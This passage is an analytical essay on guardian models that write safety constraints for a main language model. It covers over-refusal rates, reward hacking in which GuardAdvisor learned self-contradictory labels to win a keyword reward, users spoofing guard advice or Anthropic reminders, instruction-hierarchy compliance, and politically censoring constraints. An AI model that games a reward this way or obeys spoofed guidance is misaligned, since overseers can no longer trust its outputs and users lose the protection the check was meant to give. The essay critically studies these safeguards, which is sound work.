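| Supervised stage only | 68.99 | 97.78 |
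| With reinforcement learning, one new dataset | 75.24 | 95.95 |
| With reinforcement learning, seven new datasets | 87.53 | 84.28 |
| With balanced categories as well | 95.08 | 85.95 |

A likely reason for the over-caution is that most harmless inputs in the supervised stage looked like schoolwork. A real user's question about alcohol or sex resembles the harmful examples more than it resembles a maths problem, so a model can do well in training by flagging anything that doesn't look like schoolwork. Adding new kinds of harmless input makes that shortcut less useful, which fits the improvement in the table.

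The correction also led to more errors on harmful inputs. On the test set, these rose from about 68 with the supervised model to 430 with the final one, which handled about 1,490 more harmless inputs correctly. Many of those 430 inputs would presumably reach the main model without a warning. A developer who worries more about rare disasters than needless warnings might prefer an earlier version of the model, especially since needless warnings do less harm under soft gating.

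### Harmless labels with harmful explanations

The first reward for reinforcement learning checked only for keywords such as the label, so GuardAdvisor learned to earn it with output that contradicted itself. One input asked for places in the UK that sell alcohol without checking the buyer's age. The output began with the label "This is a harmless user input", then explained that an answer could enable underage drinking and that promoting such places would be harmful.

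This contradiction matters because the label decides what the main model receives. Requests labeled plainly harmless pass through unchanged, so the main model would never receive the guardian's warning about underage drinking.

Huang and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a judge model, which gives a reward of 1 only if the output passes three tests:

1. It contains exactly one valid label.
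2. The label matches the reference label.
3. The explanation supports the label and shares at least one substantive reason with the reference explanation.

The alcohol example fails because its explanation contradicts its label. Over the first six training steps, the keyword reward quickly rose to nearly 1, while the judge's reward was stricter.

Even a consistent explanation may be useless to the main model, because the judge compares it with DeepSeek-R1's explanation but doesn't evaluate the answers the main model writes with it. A vague sentence about "potential misuse" could pass all three tests if DeepSeek-R1's explanation was equally vague.

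### Which benefits appeared on which inputs

Huang and colleagues conclude that their system preserves safety, reduces over-refusal and improves answers. The evidence for these claims comes from different kinds of input.

| Claim | Evidence | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The guardian recognises risk | Measured accuracy | 3,063 harmful and 5,711 harmless |
| Answers improve | Comparisons by a judge model | Harmless inputs with noise or honesty concerns |
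| Over-refusal falls | Two worked examples | One creative request and one health question |
| Answers to harmful requests stay safe | A proof with an unmeasured term | None |
| The delay is small | Measured response times | Mixtures with up to 10% harmful inputs |

The improvement in GPT-4o mini's answers described earlier is clear for the inputs the researchers tested. The reported percentages correspond to whole-number counts out of 347 noisy inputs and 503 honesty questions, and gaps this large would almost never occur by chance in samples of that size.

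The honesty test, however, instructed the judge to rank an open admission of the model's limits above a correct solution to the user's problem. GuardAdvisor's explanation states the limit that the main model should admit, so the test rewards the main model for repeating it. This helps when the main model would otherwise invent a weather forecast, but the result doesn't show that a warning about a harmful request would lead to a safer answer.

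The evidence on over-refusal is much weaker. In one worked example, a user makes a creative request that a hard gate would have refused, and the advice steers the main model toward a romantic but non-explicit text. In the other, a user asks a factual question about reproductive health, and the advice points out its educational purpose. Both answers seem reasonable, but the researchers chose the examples and report no refusal rates for the main model with or without advice. The improvement from 68.99% to 95.08% in the training table measures how often the guardian classifies harmless inputs correctly, not how often the main model answers them.

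### A proof that depends on an unmeasured number

For harmful requests, Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical argument. Let β be the highest probability that the main model gives an unsafe answer to a flagged request despite the advice. A fixed refusal is always safe, so

risk under soft gating ≤ risk under hard gating + β.

The inequality is correct, but it only shows that soft gating is worse than hard gating by at most β, the rate at which the advice fails. The difference hardly matters if β is 0.1%, but at 20% soft gating would be a bad choice for dangerous requests. The researchers don't report β for any main model.

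They argue that β should be very small because a specific explanation makes the model more likely to begin with words such as "I cannot help with". A language model gives every possible next token a score. If the right token for the refusal leads all others by at least κ, the probability of picking a different one is at most

(|V| − 1) · e^(−κ),

where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, a lead of 15.4 guarantees that the model picks the right one at least 99% of the time. With a lead of 10, the formula gives more than 1 and so guarantees nothing. The argument therefore needs measured values of κ, which the paper doesn't give.

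The researchers also suggest forcing the start of a refusal, which they claim reduces β to zero. But a model can begin "I cannot recommend this" and then explain how to do it anyway. Forcing the complete refusal would prevent this, but it would also return the system to hard gating, which doesn't help people whose harmless requests the guardian flagged.

The researchers could have measured β with the existing test set, in which GuardAdvisor correctly flagged about 2,600 harmful inputs. If the main model had answered all of them with the advice in its prompt, and a reliable judge had counted the unsafe answers, the researchers' formula would have put an upper limit on β about 2.6 percentage points above the observed rate of unsafe answers, with 95% confidence. Comparing these answers with the main model's answers to the same inputs without the advice would have shown whether GuardAdvisor made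 it safer.

### What the added delay includes

Huang and colleagues measured the delay with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as main models. The total delay ranged from 2% to 10% depending on how many requests were harmful, because the main model answers harmful requests twice, once before the guardian's explanation arrives and once with it.

Llama takes about 842 milliseconds to answer a harmless request and about 443 to answer a harmful one, presumably because many of its answers to harmful requests are short refusals. If one request in ten is harmful, Llama alone takes 0.9 × 842 + 0.1 × 443 ≈ 802 milliseconds on average. The guardian adds about 22 milliseconds, and second answers to harmful requests add 0.1 × 443 ≈ 44, so the average rises by about 8%.

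This calculation assumes that the second answer takes as long as the first. If the advice turned short refusals into full answers of 842 milliseconds, the delay would be about 13%. The calculation also seems to leave out false flags, which lead to a second answer too. If the guardian flagged 5% of harmless requests, the delay with one harmful request in a thousand would be nearly 8% instead of under 3%.

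A system can avoid most of this by waiting for the guardian before it calls the main model. Every request then takes about 22 milliseconds longer, but none needs a second answer. Huang and colleagues also suggest starting both models together and stopping the main model as soon as the guardian flags the request. This adds almost no delay to unflagged requests, and flagged ones take little longer than the guardian's 22 milliseconds plus the time for one answer, but it requires more GPU memory.

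### Reminders in Claude

Anthropic uses something similar in its Claude apps. The core system prompt dated September 1, 2026, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), describes short notices that the company can add to a conversation, for instance "when a classifier fires". It lists six: image_reminder, cyber_warning, system_warning, ethics_reminder, ip_reminder and long_conversation_reminder. The April prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), lists the same six in a slightly longer passage.

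Anthropic adds the long-conversation reminder to the end of the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions. Claude should follow the reminder if it is relevant and otherwise continue as normal. As in soft gating, the model still writes the answer, with extra text in its prompt.

The published prompts don't include the text of the reminders or show who or what writes them. A short list of names could refer to fixed texts that a classifier selects, with no constraint writer involved, or to guidance whose details a model fills in. The developer Simon Willison has pointed out that Anthropic leaves crucial portions of Claude's system prompt unpublished, so the missing text is not unusual.

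Users can also type text that looks like a reminder from Anthropic. The prompt states that real reminders never loosen Claude's restrictions, and it advises caution toward anything in tags in the user's message. Claude can therefore tell that a reminder is fake if it would loosen those restrictions. The template for GuardAdvisor has no comparable rule, although a user could easily type "The guard model gives suggestions for this query" followed by reassuring advice.

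For some topics, Anthropic switches to a different model instead of refusing the request or adding a reminder. A safeguard can send a request for Claude Fable 5 to the less capable Claude Opus 5, because Fable's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity could cause serious damage if people misused them. Anthropic has tuned this safeguard conservatively, so it sometimes catches harmless requests. It is active in less than 5% of sessions on average. Users whose harmless requests are flagged still get an answer, though of somewhat lower quality, which makes a cautious classifier easier to justify than if it blocked requests outright.

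Claude's published prompt also covers a difficult version of the weight-loss question without a reminder. Anthropic instructs Claude not to give specific diet or exercise targets for the rest of a conversation once a user shows signs of disordered eating. Claude has to recognise the signs itself, and the instruction takes up space in every other conversation too.

Static instructions of this kind can still improve a strong model's behaviour. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, compared with the same model without a system prompt, in both single messages and longer conversations. Unlike the evidence for GuardAdvisor's advice, this result concerns answers to harmful requests. A constraint writer for a current model would have to outperform such a prompt to be worth using.

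## Where control over safety-relevant behaviour is weak

A written constraint works only as a request, because the main model can still write an answer that violates it. A barrier, such as a program that withholds a tool, works outside the model, so nothing the model writes can bypass it.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on system prompt rules that conflicted with the user's request. In one group of tests, the system prompt forbade all tool use and the user tried to get the model to use a tool. The models followed the rule in 53.2% of cases on average. A developer can guarantee that a model uses no tools by not connecting any.

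No such barrier exists for tone, but failures of tone are usually cheap. If one reply in 20 sounds colder than the constraint asked for, few users will mind. Dangerous requests are different. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and the main model gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of the dangerous ones despite the constraint. That is one harmful answer a day on average. For n dangerous requests and a failure rate f, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

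1 − (1 − f)ⁿ,

assuming that failures are independent. Over a week, with 7,000 dangerous requests, it is 99.9%. A company might accept this if the harmful answers are insults, but not if they are working instructions for a weapon.

It is also hard to show that a failure rate is low enough. After n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. McCauley and colleagues' benchmark has 499 scenarios in which the user's request conflicts with the system prompt, so a perfect score would only show that the failure rate on such scenarios is below about 0.6%. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. The constraint writer also reads the same untrusted input as the main model and can be misled by it, so the failure rate may be higher with users who want the constraint to fail.

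### When instructions conflict

The main model may receive conflicting instructions from the company that built the product, the user and the constraint writer. For example, a diet app's system prompt might tell the model to encourage users to meet their calorie targets. A user who weighs 45 kilos might then ask for a lower target, while the constraint writer, given the earlier messages, produces a constraint to give no targets and suggest seeing a doctor.

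Developers usually intend models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user's message, which outranks material such as search results. A constraint has no rank of its own, so its authority depends on where the system puts it.

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, states that Anthropic wants Claude to generally side with the company that deployed it over the user in such cases. The company may restrict what Claude does, but it may not direct Claude to harm users or keep them from help they urgently need. In the diet app, this exception would probably favour the constraint over the company's instruction.

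The constitution also affects where a developer should put the constraint. If text in the user's message claims to come from the company, Claude should normally trust it only as much as it trusts the user, though it can be less wary when the text asks for more caution. A constraint placed there could make Claude more careful but should not unlock anything the user couldn't. Claude should treat instructions in a tool result as information to consider, which it need not obey. These are Anthropic's intentions, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training may not fully achieve them.

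### How often the higher-ranked instruction wins

Models from 2024 followed the hierarchy poorly. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, put a formatting rule in the system prompt and an opposite one in the user's message, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". The six models followed such rules 75% to 91% of the time when there was no conflict, but when the rules conflicted they followed the system prompt's rule in only 9.6% to 45.8% of answers, depending on the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, also found that performance dropped sharply in every model tested when instructions conflicted.

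Newer models did much better in McCauley and colleagues' tests, following the system prompt's rule in an average of 84.6% of cases when it conflicted with the user's request. GPT-5.4 followed it in 98.3% of cases and Qwen 3 235B in 60.4%, and results also varied with the type of rule. These tests differ too much from those on older models to show how far models have improved.

| Rule in the system prompt | Held against the user, % |
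|---|---|
| Stay on the allowed topics | 97.1 |
| Avoid disparagement | 96.4 |
| Don't use one particular tool | 89.5 |
| Keep specified details from a record in the answer | 68.7 |
| Use no tools at all | 53.2 |

This is fairly good news for constraint writers, who often write constraints about topic and stance. Better wording also helps. Adding clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule raised compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on a shared set of scenarios. Compliance fell to 85.0% when the constraint also prescribed a particular refusal, but the model then had to give that refusal as well as keep the rule to count as compliant.

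An instruction's position can affect whether a model follows it as much as its rank does. For *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) wrote 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five incompatible instructions, such as five ways to capitalise the name of a data field. They kept each instruction's wording the same and changed where it appeared. A program scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. The percentages below cover only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

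Qwen 3 models followed the company's instruction in the system prompt over a later, conflicting one only 6% to 17% of the time, and Qwen 3.5 models did so 12% to 42% of the time. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models did so 63% and 76% of the time. OpenAI trained them to follow the instruction hierarchy, which probably helped, although they differ from the Qwen models in other ways. The gpt-oss models sometimes took no action, and counting those replies as failures lowers their rates to 35% and 51%.

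When two conflicting instructions shared the system message, the model followed the second only 11% to 36% of the time. If a system adds its constraint to the end of the company's system prompt, the model would therefore probably follow the company's earlier instruction in any conflict. Putting the constraint in a later message might help. On Qwen 3, moving the company's instruction after the competing one made the model follow it 20 to 48 percentage points more often, though the model then followed it in most conflicts in only three of ten configurations. Most of the instructions were single lines about software tasks, so the results may differ for constraints on tone or caution.

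Some models seem to give the system prompt less weight than the user's message. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) covers 41 conflicts between the two, including some about tone, and uses each model's behaviour when both instructions are in the user's message as a baseline. Three of eight models gave the system prompt extra weight, while two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B followed it less often than the baseline predicted.

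A developer could instead give every instruction an explicit rank, so that the constraint outranks the user but not the company's safety rules. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 ranks, marked by tags in the prompt. Leading models passed only about 40% of the tasks. To pass, a model had to follow every winning instruction, and the coding tasks had six on average, so models may follow a single constraint more often than that. But even with two ranks, every model that Laddha and colleagues tested followed the ranking in less than 95% of usable replies.

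Users rarely learn that instructions conflicted. Laddha and colleagues searched for phrases that flag a conflict or hedge the answer, and found them in at most 2.92% of replies when two instructions conflicted. In the diet app, the user would probably get either a lower calorie target or a suggestion to see a doctor, with no sign that the model had also received the opposite instruction.

### When both models miss the same thing

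A second model is most useful when it notices what the first one misses. If the constraint writer overlooks a share m₁ of dangerous requests and the unaided main model mishandles a share m₂, then the share on which both fail is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose that m₁ is 10% and m₂ is 5%. If the failures are unrelated, both models fail on 0.5% of dangerous requests. With a correlation of 0.5, they both fail on 3.8%, more than seven times as many.

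Similar training makes such a correlation likely. Two models trained on the same web pages will both have seen few examples of a rare dialect or a new drug's street name, and neither may recognise the danger in a request that uses it. Geng and colleagues found that all six models they studied, from four developers, preferred lowercase to capitals and more than ten sentences to fewer than five, and tended to leave out keywords. The researchers suggest that common patterns in the training data or the models' design could be responsible. These habits are harmless, so they are only indirect evidence of shared blind spots about safety.

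In some experiments, the constraint writer and the model it steered were closely related, so they may have shared blind spots. Zhuang and Sun used LLaMA-3-8B in both roles, and Huang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for both in their test of response times. Training on another model's output can also pass on that model's blind spots. PG-CE's constraint writer learned from GPT-4o's constraints, so it had little chance to learn about risks that GPT-4o overlooked.

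Choosing a constraint writer from a different developer may reduce the number of requests on which both models fail, but the system's developer should measure this. They could run the main model without constraints on a set of dangerous requests and compare its failure rate on the requests the constraint writer missed with its rate on the full set. If the main model fails much more often on the missed requests, the constraint writer provides less protection than its accuracy suggests.

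### Whose norms the constraints express

Kim and colleagues write that the rules in ProsocialDialog mainly reflect US culture, and that its annotators were mostly white and liberal-leaning. They warn that the rules may favour majority opinions over those of minorities, and that replies based on them could be unacceptable in other cultures or in the distant future.

A user might say that their family plans to hide a terminal diagnosis from their grandmother. A rule such as "You should be honest with your family" would lead the main model to object. But some Chinese families keep such a diagnosis from the patient out of kindness, and a user from one of them might reasonably find the objection ignorant. Kim and colleagues leave the effects of such mismatches between a rule and a user's culture to future research.

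The dataset includes each annotator's safety labels, so researchers can see where people disagreed. It also includes rules against demeaning minorities. These steps help people who study the dataset, but a rule-of-thumb in the main model's prompt is a single sentence that doesn't mention any disagreement, so the main model may present it to the user as if everyone accepted it.

PG-CE's template for political topics is more openly tied to a government's position. Zhuang and Sun, who work at Minzu University of China in Beijing, require answers on politics to quote official policy texts and pass a compliance check. The template encourages several interpretations of a policy but prohibits "historical nihilism", the Chinese Communist Party's term for accounts of history that challenge its own, including criticism of its past leaders and heroes. Under this constraint, an answer about the famine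 that followed the Great Leap Forward might quote official documents and leave out research on how many deaths the Party's policies caused.

The mechanism is the same as for the weight-loss question, and it can make censorship harder to notice than a refusal would, because a user who gets a refusal knows that the system is withholding something. A government could also easily change what the system censors to fit a new political line by updating only the constraint writer, just as developers can update Canary when norms change.

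McCauley and colleagues found that rules about permitted topics held far more often than rules that required the answer to retain specified details, although the tests may differ in difficulty. Still, a system prompt appears to be better at keeping a model away from a subject than at making it report everything relevant, which suggests that written rules may suit censors particularly well.

### Who can see the constraint

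A developer can log the input, the label, the constraint and the answer for every request. An auditor could then find every answer where the constraint ruled out a topic, or check whether users who write in one language get stricter constraints than other users. This is an advantage over a policy stored only in the main model's weights, although the log doesn't prove that the constraint influenced the answer.

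Users normally can't see any of this. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to assume that the user may not be able to read the company's instructions. They say Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even when it can't say why, and they criticise giving a weaker answer without telling the user why. If a main model behaved this way, users would learn about some constraints from its answers, but models mention conflicts so rarely that a company shouldn't rely on the answers to disclose them.

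The strongest reason to show users the constraint is that they can correct it. The person who asked about crushing their father's heart pills might explain that he has dementia and that his doctor has approved the plan. Neither model would have this information, but a user who saw the guardian's concern about consent would know to add it. Showing the constraint would also help users and journalists discover political or commercial steering that a company has no interest in reporting.

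One reason to withhold the constraint is that someone seeking a harmful answer could learn from it what the system noticed and avoid detection more easily next time. The constraint may also contain a guess about the user, such as "may have an eating disorder", that could be wrong and hurtful or reveal something private to another person using the same device. Companies may also have ordinary business reasons. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't take Claude's remarks as authoritative advice about delays.

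These are good reasons not to show every constraint in full, but they don't justify hiding that constraints exist. A company could publish its templates, add a short note such as "This answer follows our guidance on medication", and give independent auditors access to the full logs. The templates alone wouldn't be enough, because a trained constraint writer can depart from them. The case for secrecy is especially weak for political constraints, because someone who learns how to get around a ban on historical criticism gets an argument, which is much less dangerous than a recipe for a weapon.

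### Blocking and training as alternatives

Hard gating, in which a classifier blocks requests, suits a narrow set of requests that few people have a good reason to make and for which a single harmful answer would be disastrous. It works poorly for questions about medication or sex, where blocking legitimate requests is harmful. It also blocks only the requests that the classifier recognises, though a second classifier that checks the finished answer can catch some of the rest.

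Another approach is to train the main model to apply the policy itself, as in deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024. A model first receives a request with the relevant safety policy, then writes reasoning that refers to the policy and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, selects good examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a judge that can read the policy.

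Safe-completions, a training method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, rewards answers for being as helpful as possible within the safety policy and penalises unsafe content. Earlier safety training largely taught models to decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. Safe-completions aims for the same kind of answer as soft gating does, but without a written warning in the prompt.

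A model trained in either way can apply its policy to every request, including those that a constraint writer would miss, and doesn't depend on a warning that other text in the prompt might override. It also doesn't need a second model when it answers. But the company has to retrain the model to change the policy, and customers without access to the weights can't do that. Deliberative alignment produces reasoning that mentions the policy. A developer may be able to read this reasoning, but it doesn't necessarily show everything that influenced the answer.

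Training can also change more than the developer intended. Askell and Carlsmith worry that if Claude learned to always recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when this didn't serve the user, it might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping. A written constraint with the same advice leaves the weights unchanged, so it affects only the answers written under it. Written constraints are therefore better suited than training to local or temporary rules, such as new advice about a medicine or one company's limits on legal questions.

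Written constraints work well with training that teaches the main model how much authority a constraint has. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes one such method, in which Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the training requests to conflict with the system prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the main model for working out the conflict, following the system prompt and still helping with the rest of the request. Developers can later add new guidance rules to the system prompt. However, such training may not carry over to unfamiliar conflicts. When Geng and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four types of conflict and tested it on two others, the gains were inconsistent.

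A product could use all three methods for different requests. A classifier would block a request for a nerve agent, and the company would accept some false flags because a single failure could kill many people. For the question about the father's pills, a main model with good safety training would already write a careful answer, and a constraint could add the local law on consent or the name of a helpline. The question about sorting a list in Python would go straight to the main model. If the constraint writer missed the danger in a request, the main model's training would still offer some protection, unless that model missed the danger too.
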